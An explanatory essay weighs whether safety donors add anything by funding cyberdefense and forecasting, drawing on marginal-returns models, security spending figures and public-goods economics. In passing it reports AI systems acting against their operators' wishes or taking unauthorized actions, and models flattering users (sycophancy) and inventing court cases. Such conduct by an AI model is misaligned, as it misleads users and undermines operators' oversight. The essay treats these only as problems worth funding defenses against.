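# The Neglectedness Objection to Funding Cyberdefense and Forecasting as AI Safety

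## What is being funded and what it means for money to add something

Safety philanthropy is money donated to reduce severe harms from advanced AI. Much of it pays for research on how to train AI models, how to test them, and what goes on inside them. Some of it pays for systemic safety, which is work that makes the world around AI systems safer without changing the systems themselves. Cyberdefense and judgmental forecasting are two kinds of systemic safety. One objection to funding them is that governments, companies and investors already spend heavily on both, so a safety donor would add little even if the work is useful. This objection concerns neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives.

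### Cyberdefense and judgmental forecasting

Cyberdefense means preventing, finding and repairing weaknesses and intrusions in computer systems, and safety funders are mostly interested in using AI to do it. Suppose thousands of programs rely on the same free software library to open image files. A programmer left out a check on the size of incoming files, so a malformed picture can make the library run an attacker's instructions. An AI tool scans the source code, finds the missing check, builds a picture that triggers the fault to confirm it is real, and writes a few lines to repair it. The volunteer who maintains the library reviews the repair and publishes it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity grant program* includes both finding flaws in code and patching them automatically among its project ideas, along with more routine jobs such as sorting security incidents by urgency.

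Judgmental forecasting means using judgment to estimate the probabilities of future events when data alone do not settle them, then scoring those estimates against what happened. The *Request for Proposals* for forecasting projects from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, contrasts this with weather forecasting and financial trading, which draw on large sets of structured data. Forecasters have to rely more on judgment when the subject is an untested technology, or an event such as nuclear war that has no record to extrapolate from.

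A forecaster might be asked, "Will these two governments sign a ceasefire before 1 July?" She reads the news, looks up how often comparable talks have succeeded, and answers 20%. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, her penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The penalty is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, if there is no ceasefire, and 0.8 squared, or 0.64, if there is one. A single result is weak evidence of skill, but the average over hundreds of questions reflects whether she gives high probabilities to things that then happen, and whether events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts more than simple ones. For example, they may need to compare the chance of a ceasefire if sanctions stay with the chance if they end.

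The argument for counting cyberdefense and forecasting as AI safety, even though neither makes an AI model behave better, is that a well-behaved model can still do great harm if the wrong people control it or if the right people make a terrible decision with it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that machine-learning (ML) systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software could take control of the ML system too. Some models may also be too dangerous to spread, and their owners will need secure computers to store them. For decision-making, the paper draws an analogy to the Cold War, when nuclear weapons worked as designed but misunderstanding and political turbulence still brought the world close to catastrophe several times.

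### Where the grouping came from

The 2021 paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, grouped cyberdefense and forecasting together. It divided safety research into four problems: robustness (withstanding attacks and rare events), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (steering what systems pursue) and "External Safety" (using ML against dangers in the setting where people operate AI). A later version renamed the fourth problem "Systemic Safety". The paper worked out two examples of this problem, cybersecurity and informed decision-making, and called its approach to the second speculative.

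The paper addressed mainstream ML researchers and mostly left the largest dangers implicit. Its first author, Dan Hendrycks, was more direct in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He wrote that software flaws could let powerful models proliferate, which might be worse than the proliferation of nuclear weapons, and that better decision tools would reduce reliance on gut reactions in a crisis.

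A year later Hendrycks co-wrote *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that covered much of the same ground but focused on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The post added a longer causal chain to the case for cyberdefense, in which automated attacks on power grids and other infrastructure could bring great powers into conflict and give them reasons to build weapons they would otherwise avoid, including AI weapons. To support work on forecasting, it cited the Cuban Missile Crisis and the danger that an AI developer may rush out a system because it wrongly believes its rivals are further ahead.

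Both documents rated each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress to expect from more effort).

| Problem and year | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefense, 2021 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cyberdefense, 2022 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Forecasting and decision-making, 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecasting and decision-making, 2022 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

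So by 2022 both areas had the top score for neglectedness. The post gave one reason for each: security researchers were short of computing power, and few people cared about superforecasting (finding and training unusually accurate forecasters), let alone ML for forecasting.

These are weak grounds for a judgment about money. The 2021 paper measured neglectedness by attention at leading ML conferences, giving a problem three points if few papers on it appeared there. An industry could spend billions of dollars on security products without changing that score. The 2022 post's reason for cyberdefense is a shortage of one input, which can occur as easily in a well-funded field as in a poorly funded one. The post also gave the top score to all four of its alignment problems, so the score does not single out these two areas. The 2021 paper called its table a rough sketch, noted that a crowded problem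 can have neglected parts, and warned that neglected problems would become overcrowded if the whole community acted on the scores at once.

Under "Criticisms" of cyberdefense, the 2022 post listed the view that people should fund the area only in an exploratory way before making large commitments. It also listed the view that better security in general does not help against existential risk, though particular ML models might need protection from theft. The post did not endorse every criticism it listed, but it limited the area to clearly defensive work, such as detectors of malicious programs, and excluded automated tools for breaking into systems. It called the forecasting area tentative because work on prediction might make AI more capable in general.

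All of these scores are out of date and cannot show a donor what a grant would add today. In 2022 the post judged forecasting to be "fairly outside the capabilities of current models". By the time Coefficient Giving closed its call for proposals in February 2026, it was describing AI forecasters as close to the pooled accuracy of non-expert humans and likely soon to match or beat the best human forecasters. Funding has also shifted since 2022.

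### Marginal dollars and what they change

Grantmakers use "marginal dollar" to mean the next dollar on top of everything people are already spending. For example, some parents in a village want a $10,000 set of swings for the playground and have raised $9,500. If a newcomer gives the last $500, those are marginal dollars.

The gift's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If nobody else would have closed the gap, the newcomer's $500 gives the children swings they would not otherwise have had. If the village council would have paid the $500 a month later, the children get one extra month on the swings, and the council has $500 to use elsewhere. If the council spends it on mending a footpath, the newcomer has in effect bought a footpath repair and an extra month of swings. Grantmakers call it funging when a grant pays for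 something that another funder would have paid for, so that its real effect is whatever that funder does with the freed money.

Additionality is the share of the funded work that would have happened later or not at all without the grant. If the newcomer instead spends the $500 on five benches, two of which the council was about to buy, the gift adds three benches and its additionality is three-fifths.

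Gifts also change what other people give. A neighbor who hears about the newcomer may decide the playground is a serious project and give too. This is called crowding in. Another neighbor, who had meant to give $200, may see that the fund is full and keep the money. This is called crowding out. The playground is also a public good. Children whose parents gave nothing can use it, so private buyers pay for too little of it.

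To compare whole fields, effective altruists use a formula with three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a careers-advice nonprofit, credits Coefficient Giving with the original framework and calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. The forum post *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* writes them out as importance, tractability and neglectedness:

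importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply the three, and "% of the problem solved" cancels, as does "% increase in resources". What remains is good done per extra dollar.

Importance is how much better the world would be for each percentage point of the problem solved. Tractability is how much of the problem would be solved by a 1% increase in the resources spent on it. Neglectedness is the percentage by which a given amount of money would increase those resources, which depends on the present budget. A gift of $100,000 raises the resources of a $10 million field by 1%, and those of a $10 billion field by 0.001%. If the two fields were equally important and tractable, the gift would do a thousand times as much good in the smaller one.

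Returns diminish because funders tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for later funding. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of a field's budget solves about the same amount of the problem. On that assumption, an additional dollar does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the budget, and the neglectedness objection follows almost directly from the size of the budgets.

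Three things complicate the step from the formula to a decision about a grant. One is how broadly to define the problem. "Cybersecurity" includes every bank's fraud department, while "protecting the computers that hold frontier AI models" is a field with far fewer people and a far smaller budget. 80,000 Hours accepts that narrow problems will often look better than broad ones, but insists on using the same definition throughout. That rules out combining the importance of cybersecurity as a whole with the budget of one part of it.

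Some spending reduces AI risk by accident. A software company that hardens its products to keep its customers also makes them harder for a hostile AI to break into, even if nobody there is thinking about AI risk. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and counts it as lowering tractability instead, because other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches. So an advocate cannot answer the objection just by saying that commercial spending has a different purpose. That spending still lowers the product of the three factors by lowering tractability, even if it doesn't change neglectedness. Low spending can also make an area look better than it is, because it is a good sign only if other funders are staying away for bad reasons.

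Finally, the formula treats each extra dollar given as an extra dollar in the field. The playground example shows why this may not be true. If other funders withdraw 60 cents for every dollar a philanthropist gives, the field's resources grow by only 40 cents, and the good done shrinks in proportion. If a grant attracts other donors, the total grows by more than the grant.

### Who else is paying

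Government agencies, security firms and AI companies all fund work on cyberdefense or forecasting. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, develops new technologies for US national security. Its projects have included the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, pays for risky research on behalf of the US intelligence agencies, and according to IARPA's *About Us* page, one of its programs launched the superforecasting industry. Security firms sell protection, so they build what paying customers want. AI companies sell the models that defenders use and also give away some money and model access. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* commits $10 million in model credits, with security firms such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits among the first recipients, and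 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from seven technology companies and AI labs for the security of open-source software.

Safety philanthropists are the fifth kind, and the neglectedness objection is addressed to them. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving. Its head of AI safety grantmaking reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Philanthropists disagree about whether to fund cyberdefense and forecasting. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* program lists security technologies and AI-assisted forecasting among four "underexplored approaches" to the risks of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund in March 2026, though it still makes key forecasting grants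 through other funds. The question for any of these donors is what their next dollar for cyberdefense or forecasting would change, given what governments, companies and other donors already spend there.

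## The objection that these fields already have enough money

The objection to funding cyberdefense is an argument in four steps:

1. Funders tend to take the best opportunities in a field first, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before it.
2. Governments, companies and investors already spend very large sums on cyberdefense, and they have their own reasons to continue.
3. Someone has therefore probably paid for the best projects already, or soon will.
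4. So a safety donor's dollar will do more good in a field where nobody else will pay.

The same argument applies to forecasting, which intelligence agencies, prediction markets and philanthropists have funded. But the objection is stronger for cyberdefense, because its budgets are much larger.

*Concave and convex altruism*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, points out that an extra dollar also often has less effect on a single project that already has plenty of money. For example, a hospital's first security analyst notices intrusions that nobody was watching for, while the fiftieth mostly rechecks alerts that colleagues have already seen.

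Donny Feng gives another reason to prefer neglected areas, one that does not depend on diminishing returns. Other people are unlikely to fund a neglected area later, so a donor there is less likely to duplicate their work. In a crowded field, the risk of duplication is high even for excellent projects. Suppose a bank's payment system has a serious flaw that nobody has paid to fix. The repair would do a lot of good, so returns have not diminished. But the bank loses money with every theft and will probably pay for the repair within a year, so a donor who pays today only makes the repair happen sooner. This makes the objection harder to answer, because a donor who finds a good unfunded project also has to explain why no bank, ministry or security firm will fund it next year.

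### The logarithmic model

80,000 Hours' assumption that each doubling of a field's budget solves about the same amount of the problem can be written as an equation. If S is total spending in a field and B is the good that this spending does, then

B = k × ln(S)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant for the field. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

value of the next dollar = k ÷ S

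In terms of the three-factor formula, k combines importance and tractability, and dividing by S accounts for neglectedness.

One way to get a logarithmic curve is to treat a field as a set of separate problems, each solved once total spending reaches some threshold. Nobody knows the thresholds in advance, and they range from thousands of dollars to billions. If as many thresholds lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, and so on, then each tenfold increase in spending solves the same number of problems but costs ten times as much as the previous one.

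Suppose a donor can add $10 million to a field that already spends $200 billion or to one that spends $200 million. If k is the same in both, the next dollar is worth one thousandth as much in the larger field. For the whole $10 million the gap is slightly smaller, a factor of about 976, because the gift raises the smaller field's spending by 5%.

The larger field can make up for this only if its k is about a thousand times as large, and tractability probably can't account for most of that difference. Suppose that doubling the budget for a typical problem solves 10% of it. Doubling the budget for a problem ten times as tractable would solve all of it, and few problems are that easy. For a problem a tenth as tractable, a doubling would solve 1%, so solving 10% would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times the money. Most problems that people can solve are easier than that. Tractability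 therefore usually varies by a factor of about a hundred, so even if the larger field were at the top of that range and the smaller one at the bottom, the larger field would still have to be ten times as important.

### What the world spends on security

The $200 billion in the example is a little below the actual figure. In July 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) projected that worldwide spending on information security would rise from $193 billion in 2024 to $213 billion in 2025 and $240 billion in 2026. *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025), a Gartner update from that September, raised the 2026 estimate to $244 billion. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner's third-quarter 2026 forecast is $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027.

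These totals are for "end-user spending", which is what buyers pay for security products and services. In Gartner's July 2025 breakdown for 2026, software accounts for $121 billion, services for $93 billion and network security for $26 billion. The breakdown has no separate line for the wages of companies' own security staff, so the total cost of cybersecurity may be higher.

The US federal government has two cyber budgets. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the White House requested $12.2 billion for civilian agencies for fiscal year 2027, slightly less than the estimated $12.5 billion for 2026. The Department of Homeland Security gets the largest share, about $3 billion, because its duties include security across the civilian government. The Justice Department is next with $1.3 billion.

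MeriTalk reports a defense cyber request of nearly $20.5 billion for 2027, up from about $15.1 billion in 2026. The 2027 request consists of $12.1 billion for cybersecurity, $7.7 billion for operations in cyberspace and $633 million for research and development. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025), the total in the 2026 request included classified programs. "Cybersecurity" in that request covered weapons systems, military contractors and new cryptography as well as ordinary networks, and "operations" covered attack as well as defense.

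The two requests for 2027 total about $32.7 billion. Adding that to Gartner's total would probably count some purchases twice, since agencies also buy commercial security products. Congress may change the amounts. The administration originally requested $11.7 billion for civilian agencies in 2026, and GovWin puts the latest estimate about $800 million higher. That increase is more than twice the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

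### Whether the money all buys the same thing

Putting all $247.5 billion into the model as a single S makes sense only if every dollar goes toward the problem the donor cares about, and much of it clearly does not. A retailer's subscription to a fraud filter does little to stop a hostile state from stealing an AI model. The *FY2027 Budget Request* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) describes part of its cyber spending as building "a cyber force capable of delivering greater lethality". That spending may be a good use of public money, but it does not repair the image library from the earlier example.

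Some narrower totals are much smaller. Software Strategies Blog calculates from Gartner's data that security products with AI in them account for $48.5 billion of 2026 spending, or 19.6% of the total. Gartner (2026) also forecasts a market for "securing AI", which it expects to grow 68.7% in a year to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. This market consists of software and platforms that help organizations use AI safely and comply with regulation (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*). The figure therefore mostly reflects spending by AI companies' customers, and gives little information about the security of the companies that build the models.

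The table shows how much the value of the next dollar depends on the total chosen. The last column gives that value as a fraction of what the dollar would be worth in a $200 million field, with k the same in every row.

| Total used for S | 2026 spending | Relative value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All information security, worldwide | $247.5 billion | 1/1,240 |
| Security products with AI in them, worldwide | $48.5 billion | 1/240 |
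| US federal cyber budget, civilian and defense | $27.6 billion | 1/140 |
| Securing AI, worldwide | about $2.8 billion | 1/14 |
| US defense cyber research and development | $0.6 billion | 1/3 |

A donor cannot answer the objection just by choosing a lower row, because k changes too. A narrower field has a smaller budget, but solving it also does less good. A single funder who controlled all security spending and wanted only to reduce catastrophic risks from AI would move money to wherever it did more good, until an extra dollar did the same good in every part of the field. Under the logarithmic model, that happens when each part's share of the money equals its share of k. A part with 1% of the budget would then have 1% of the possible benefit, and a donor would gain nothing by singling it out.

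Actual buyers have other goals, which leaves openings for a donor. Suppose buyers spend 0.1% of $200 billion, or $200 million, on a part of security that accounts for 10% of the field's potential to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The next dollar there is worth 100 times the average for the field. If the same part accounts for only 0.01% of that potential, the next dollar is worth a tenth of the average, even though the part looks just as neglected.

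Gartner's reasons for the growth in spending include rising threats, regulation, higher defense budgets and the move from companies' own machines to cloud services. These suggest that buyers' priorities differ from a safety donor's. Buyers are protecting themselves and complying with the law, which sometimes helps with AI risk, but none of these reasons would lead them to divide their money according to how much each part of the field would reduce that risk.

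### Chaver's survey of security for advanced AI

The world totals do not show how many people work on the parts of security that matter most for advanced AI. Abbey Chaver made a rough estimate in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. Chaver works at the funder Coefficient Giving but presented the survey as a personal view.

Chaver identified the main lines of security work relevant to global catastrophic risks, then compared their importance with the money and attention they receive. Chaver left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Chaver estimated how many people work in each area by listing organizations and guessing how many people at each contribute to relevant projects.

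Chaver sorted the work into three categories. The first, "responding to AI cyber capabilities", had the most mainstream awareness and resources, and Chaver expected the US government and OpenAI's resilience fund to put more money into it. Chaver called the second, protecting AI models and computing hardware from human attackers, highly neglected except for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The third, protecting computer systems from AI that acts against its operators' wishes, was also very neglected, and Chaver thought people outside the AI safety community were highly unlikely to work on it.

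From the neglected work Chaver drew up a shortlist of five problems in "AI infrastructure security". Broadly, they concern who can get access to powerful AI and whether the AI can take actions that nobody authorized. Some of the estimates were:

| Area of work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
| Showing where media and digital evidence come from, and who people are online | 150–200 |
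| Securing code written by AI | 120–150 |
| The whole shortlist | about 120 |

Chaver estimated that the shortlist has the equivalent of 40–60 full-time people. The figure of 150–200 people in critical infrastructure counts everyone who contributes, however little time they give, so the two aren't comparable. Counted the same way, the shortlist has 120 people, somewhat fewer than critical infrastructure. The gap is larger for individual problems, because those 120 people are divided among five problems, one of which has between one and five people.

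The survey gives the objection some support. Chaver, who works at a major safety funder, says that critical infrastructure, red-teaming and tests of AI models' hacking ability are important but already have relatively good funding, talent and awareness, and does not recommend any of them as a top priority. Chaver therefore thinks a large part of cyberdefense needs extra people less than other security work does.

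Chaver's figure of 200 people covers contributors to specific projects, such as rewriting infrastructure code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Far more people protect the world's power grids, hospitals and water systems. If each of the 200 worked full time and cost $400,000 a year, the work would cost $80 million, about 0.03% of what Gartner says the world spends on security. If a grant would pay for more of this specific work, $80 million is the better figure for S, as long as the donor also counts only the benefits of this work.

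Chaver's estimates are too rough to rely on much by themselves. Chaver described the investigation as "relatively shallow" and said it probably missed independent and unpublished research. Missing unpublished work could be a serious omission, since AI companies and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their defenses secret. The post is also partly meant to recruit, and encourages readers to take jobs on the shortlist and apply to Coefficient Giving for money.

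A field may also have few people for reasons other than a lack of money. Chaver thought the work on the shortlist mainly lacked experienced people, especially security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers and national security agencies, and people who had built AI infrastructure. Donors cannot give a new security engineer ten years' experience, but they can pay for experienced people to change careers or start organizations, and Coefficient Giving offers grants for both. Chaver also found that there is often no organization outside the AI companies to turn policy researchers' proposals into working technology. A donor could pay to start one, but AI companies would still have to adopt what it built.

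### Whether funders take the best projects first

The logarithmic model is also only one possible account of how returns diminish. Oesterheld (2020) argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that people usually measure neglectedness by the resources already invested because these are easier to measure than the value of the next dollar. To estimate that value from the resources invested, they need to know the scale and shape of the curve relating the two, which differ between problems.

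When one field is a thousand times larger than another, the penalty for size depends heavily on the shape of the returns curve. If benefit grows with the square root of spending, so that quadrupling a budget doubles the good it does, the next dollar in the $200 billion field is worth about 1/32 as much as in the $200 million field, rather than the 1/1,000 implied by logarithmic returns. If benefit instead approaches a ceiling, and each doubling of the budget closes half of the remaining gap, the next dollar in the larger field is worth only a millionth as much. Returns diminish in all three cases, so a donor who knows only that much cannot tell which penalty to apply.

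A field with a large budget may be saturated, or it may be working on a very big problem. A few hundred million dollars might pay for every worthwhile project in a small research field, but it would barely begin to protect every hospital, factory and phone in the world.

All of these curves also depend on funders choosing projects in roughly the right order. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* discusses this for thinking, but it applies equally to money. People can work on the most promising ideas first only if they can tell fairly reliably which ones those are. The essay adds that the familiar picture of picking the low-hanging fruit first largely "assumes the conclusion" that returns diminish.

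In security, buyers decide which projects get funded first. A company that has just suffered a break-in pays for whatever would have stopped it, and a military contractor pays for whatever its certification requires. Neither has to ask which project would do the most good for everyone, so a donor might still find an excellent unfunded project after others have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. But if projects vary enormously in quality and buyers have funded even a few of the outstanding ones by following their own interests, most of the possible benefit may already have been achieved. According to the essay, returns can be worse than logarithmic when projects vary this much, in which case the simple model overestimates the value of more funding in a crowded field.

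The model also fits security less well than it fits problems where progress accumulates. A vaccine developed last year still exists this year, but a company that stops paying for network monitoring loses that protection almost at once, and programmers introduce new flaws every day. Much of the $247.5 billion therefore goes to keeping defenses at their current level, and good projects can appear this year that nobody could have funded last year.

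This weakens the claim that the best projects are gone, but it doesn't affect Feng's other reason. When a new flaw appears in a bank's systems, either the bank or a donor could pay to fix it, and the bank has more to lose. The objection is weakest where the damage from a flaw is spread over so many people that none of them would find it worth paying for the repair.

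## The reply that markets and governments leave public goods unpaid for

People who favor funding cyberdefense and forecasting reply that work nobody has a reason to buy can go unfunded even when total spending on a field is large. An organization has little reason to pay to prevent a break-in that would mostly hurt other people, whatever the world spends in total. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. If the reply is right, externalities leave funding gaps in predictable places, and donors can look for them.

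### How much a firm spends when others share the loss

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a widely used model of how much a firm should spend to protect information such as a customer list. In the model, the firm knows how likely an attack is to succeed without further spending, how much it would lose, and how quickly spending lowers the risk. Each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. A firm that cares only about its average result keeps spending until one more dollar saves just one dollar of expected loss.

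Suppose a firm is certain to face an attack. If it spends z dollars on security, the attack succeeds with probability

0.5 ÷ (z/100,000 + 1)

So the risk is 50% with no spending and 25% with $100,000. If a breach would cost the firm $1 million, its expected loss plus its spending comes to

$1,000,000 × 0.5 ÷ (z/100,000 + 1) + z

This is lowest when z is about $124,000. If a breach would also cost the firm's customers and suppliers $3 million, the total loss would be $4 million instead of $1 million, and the best spending for society would rise to about $347,000.

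| Losses counted | Best spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to everyone | Loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $124,000 | 22% | $894,000 | $1,018,000 |
| Everyone's | $347,000 | 11% | $447,000 | $794,000 |

The firm stops at $124,000 because the next dollar would save it only $1. That dollar would also save other people $3, but the firm has no reason to pay for their savings. As a result, everyone together ends up $224,000 worse off than they could be. The 2002 model left out costs to other people, but Gordon and colleagues later extended it to include them, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes.

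Firms can also raise or lower one another's risk. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, modeled a network in which malicious software spreads from one computer to the next. People who protect their own machines also protect their neighbors, who pay nothing for it. Spending in the model always fell short of what was best for the network, and in some situations people became less willing to pay for protection as more others bought it.

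In a real attack, the losses to others can be larger than in the worked example. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that paralyzes computer networks, through accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs, and the drug maker Merck could not fill some vaccine orders. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (*Pirates without Borders*, 2020) identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the attack hit directly. They conservatively estimate that those companies' customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the companies themselves lost.

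NotPetya was the most damaging cyberattack in history at the time of the study, and most breaches do not stop a company from operating, so four to one is probably well above the usual ratio. Companies may also bear some of the harm later. Customers harmed by NotPetya were more likely to drop the supplier responsible for the disruption, which gives suppliers a reason to take some of their customers' losses into account.

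The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations, according to Martin in *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group*. DW reports that most of this was lost output at the carmaker and its suppliers, but the estimate does not separate the company's own share from everyone else's.

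### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, a firm's best spending never exceeds about 37% of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. The firm in the worked example spends $124,000 against an expected loss of $500,000, or about 25%, which is close to the largest share that any firm with a curve of that shape would spend.

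Lelarge proved that the ceiling holds for any curve on which each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. Baryshnikov proved this independently, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). A firm faces roughly this kind of curve if it can choose among many independent protections, each cutting the risk by some percentage, and buys the best value first.

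The proof is short. Let r be the share of the original risk that remains when the firm stops spending. At that point one more dollar saves one dollar, so it removes a fraction of the remaining risk equal to 1 ÷ (remaining expected loss). Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Cutting the risk to r therefore took at most ln(1/r) times the remaining expected loss, which is itself r times the original expected loss. So

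best spending ÷ original expected loss ≤ r × ln(1/r)

The right-hand side is largest when r is 1/e, or about 0.37, and its value there is also 1/e.

The ceiling does not hold for some other curves. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered threats that a firm can eliminate if it spends enough. The best spending can then approach 50% of the expected loss, or 100% if the curve is allowed to be slightly less smooth. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm already had some basic security, so it faced no new fixed costs.

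Where the ceiling holds, it applies to the firm's own loss. If other people bear three-quarters of the total, the firm will spend at most about 9% of the total expected loss. But the ceiling also applies to the spending that would be best for society. In the worked example, a planner who counted everyone's losses would still accept an 11% chance of a breach. Successful attacks alone therefore do not show that people spend too little on security. An advocate has to show that someone other than the buyer would bear much of the loss.

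The original model also covers only a single, one-time decision. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts and defenses that become obsolete. In this version, defenders do better if they keep adjusting their spending as attacks arrive, which a one-time grant does not allow.

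### Shared code, poor defenders and catastrophic losses

Open-source software is a public good. Suppose a thorough check of the image library from the earlier example would cost $200,000 and would save each of 10,000 companies $100 in expected losses. The check is worth $1 million in total, but no company would pay $200,000 to save $100. The companies could split the bill at $20 each, but any of them would do better by letting the others pay. The funding shortfall is smaller when some users are large enough to gain even if they paid for the whole check, or when a few large users can easily agree to share the cost. The companies that gave jointly to the Linux Foundation for open-source security shared the cost.

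Some defenders would gain from more security but cannot afford it. Suppose a small hospital faces the same risks as the firm in the worked example but can raise only $20,000 for security. With that budget, its chance of a breach is 42%, and the next dollar would save the hospital about $3.50 and society as a whole about $14. At the firm, which could afford its full $124,000, the next dollar would save society $4.

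However, the worst-defended organization is not always the best one to help. On one of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, protecting very exposed information is so expensive that the firm should not try. In one of their examples, a firm with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is already above about 70%. If a successful attack would also cost other people $1.2 million, some spending is worthwhile for society until that chance reaches about 93%. A donor who wants to help poorly defended organizations therefore needs to know how much risk a grant would remove, as well as how much risk they face.

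A rare catastrophe can cost other people far more than it costs the company responsible, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a breach that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm to others is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million. If the 37% ceiling held, the company would spend less than $370,000 a year on prevention. The theft of a dangerous AI model might be a case like this.

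Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or national assets. They pointed out that people facing ruin are usually risk-averse and would spend more than the model's recommended amount. But a company is averse to its own ruin, and a $100 billion disaster would ruin it no more than a $1 billion one. Governments have better reasons to prevent such disasters, since their citizens would bear the losses, but each government has little reason to count the losses in other countries.

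### Questions that prediction markets reward poorly

A public forecast is also a public good, because an official can read it online without paying. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, produce such forecasts as a by-product of betting. Traders profit from correcting a price, but their profit has little to do with how useful the corrected price would be to anyone else.

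Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) concludes that markets on a wide range of important topics would need subsidies. Savers stay away because one trader's gain is another's loss, so their money would not grow as it does in shares or bonds. Gamblers want quick and exciting results. On one betting exchange in March 2024, people had bet £227,421 on a minor tennis match in progress and only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer. Skilled traders profit from savers and gamblers, so they stay away too.

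Long waits also distort the prices. Suppose an event five years away has a 1% chance of happening, a contract pays $1 if it does, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A buyer will pay at most 0.8 cents for the contract. Someone betting against the event will pay at most 78 cents for a contract that almost certainly returns $1, because 78 cents would grow to about $1 elsewhere in five years. So at any price between 0.8 and 22 cents, nobody who knows the true probability has a reason to trade. An official who reads the price as a probability could overestimate the risk twentyfold.

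*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes this mechanism and how it moves prices closer to 50% when the deadline is further away. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) calls market prices "discounted probabilities" for the same reason. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found the pattern in trading data. On the exchange Kalshi, prices for distant events were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones in every subject area. Polymarket showed the same pattern in the three areas the study could compare. A market could remove much of the distortion by paying interest on the money traders tie up, but savers would still have no reason to prefer it to an ordinary investment.

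Markets also give traders less reason to research conditional questions. A market on what will happen if a government lifts sanctions has to cancel all the bets if the sanctions stay. If the chance of lifting them is 10%, a trader whose research would earn $1,000 when the bets count can expect only $100 from it. And traders who correctly predict the very worst events, such as human extinction, will never collect.

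Coefficient Giving made a similar argument about AI companies in its call for proposals. It expected companies to improve their models' general abilities and wanted to add "something that AI companies may not provide by default". Customers notice when a model invents court cases, so companies have a reason to prevent it. Subtler errors and biases may not hurt sales, even though they make a model's reasoning unreliable. Coefficient Giving thought that commercial incentives worsened sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, because mild flattery often pleases customers.

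The call's ideas for filling these gaps included tests of whether a model changes its answer when a user rewords the question, and tools that break vague questions such as "What will be the overall effect of X?" into measurable ones. Coefficient Giving considered such tools especially important for global catastrophes, where forecasters rarely get quick feedback. It planned to give $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, but later decided to wind down the fund behind the call.

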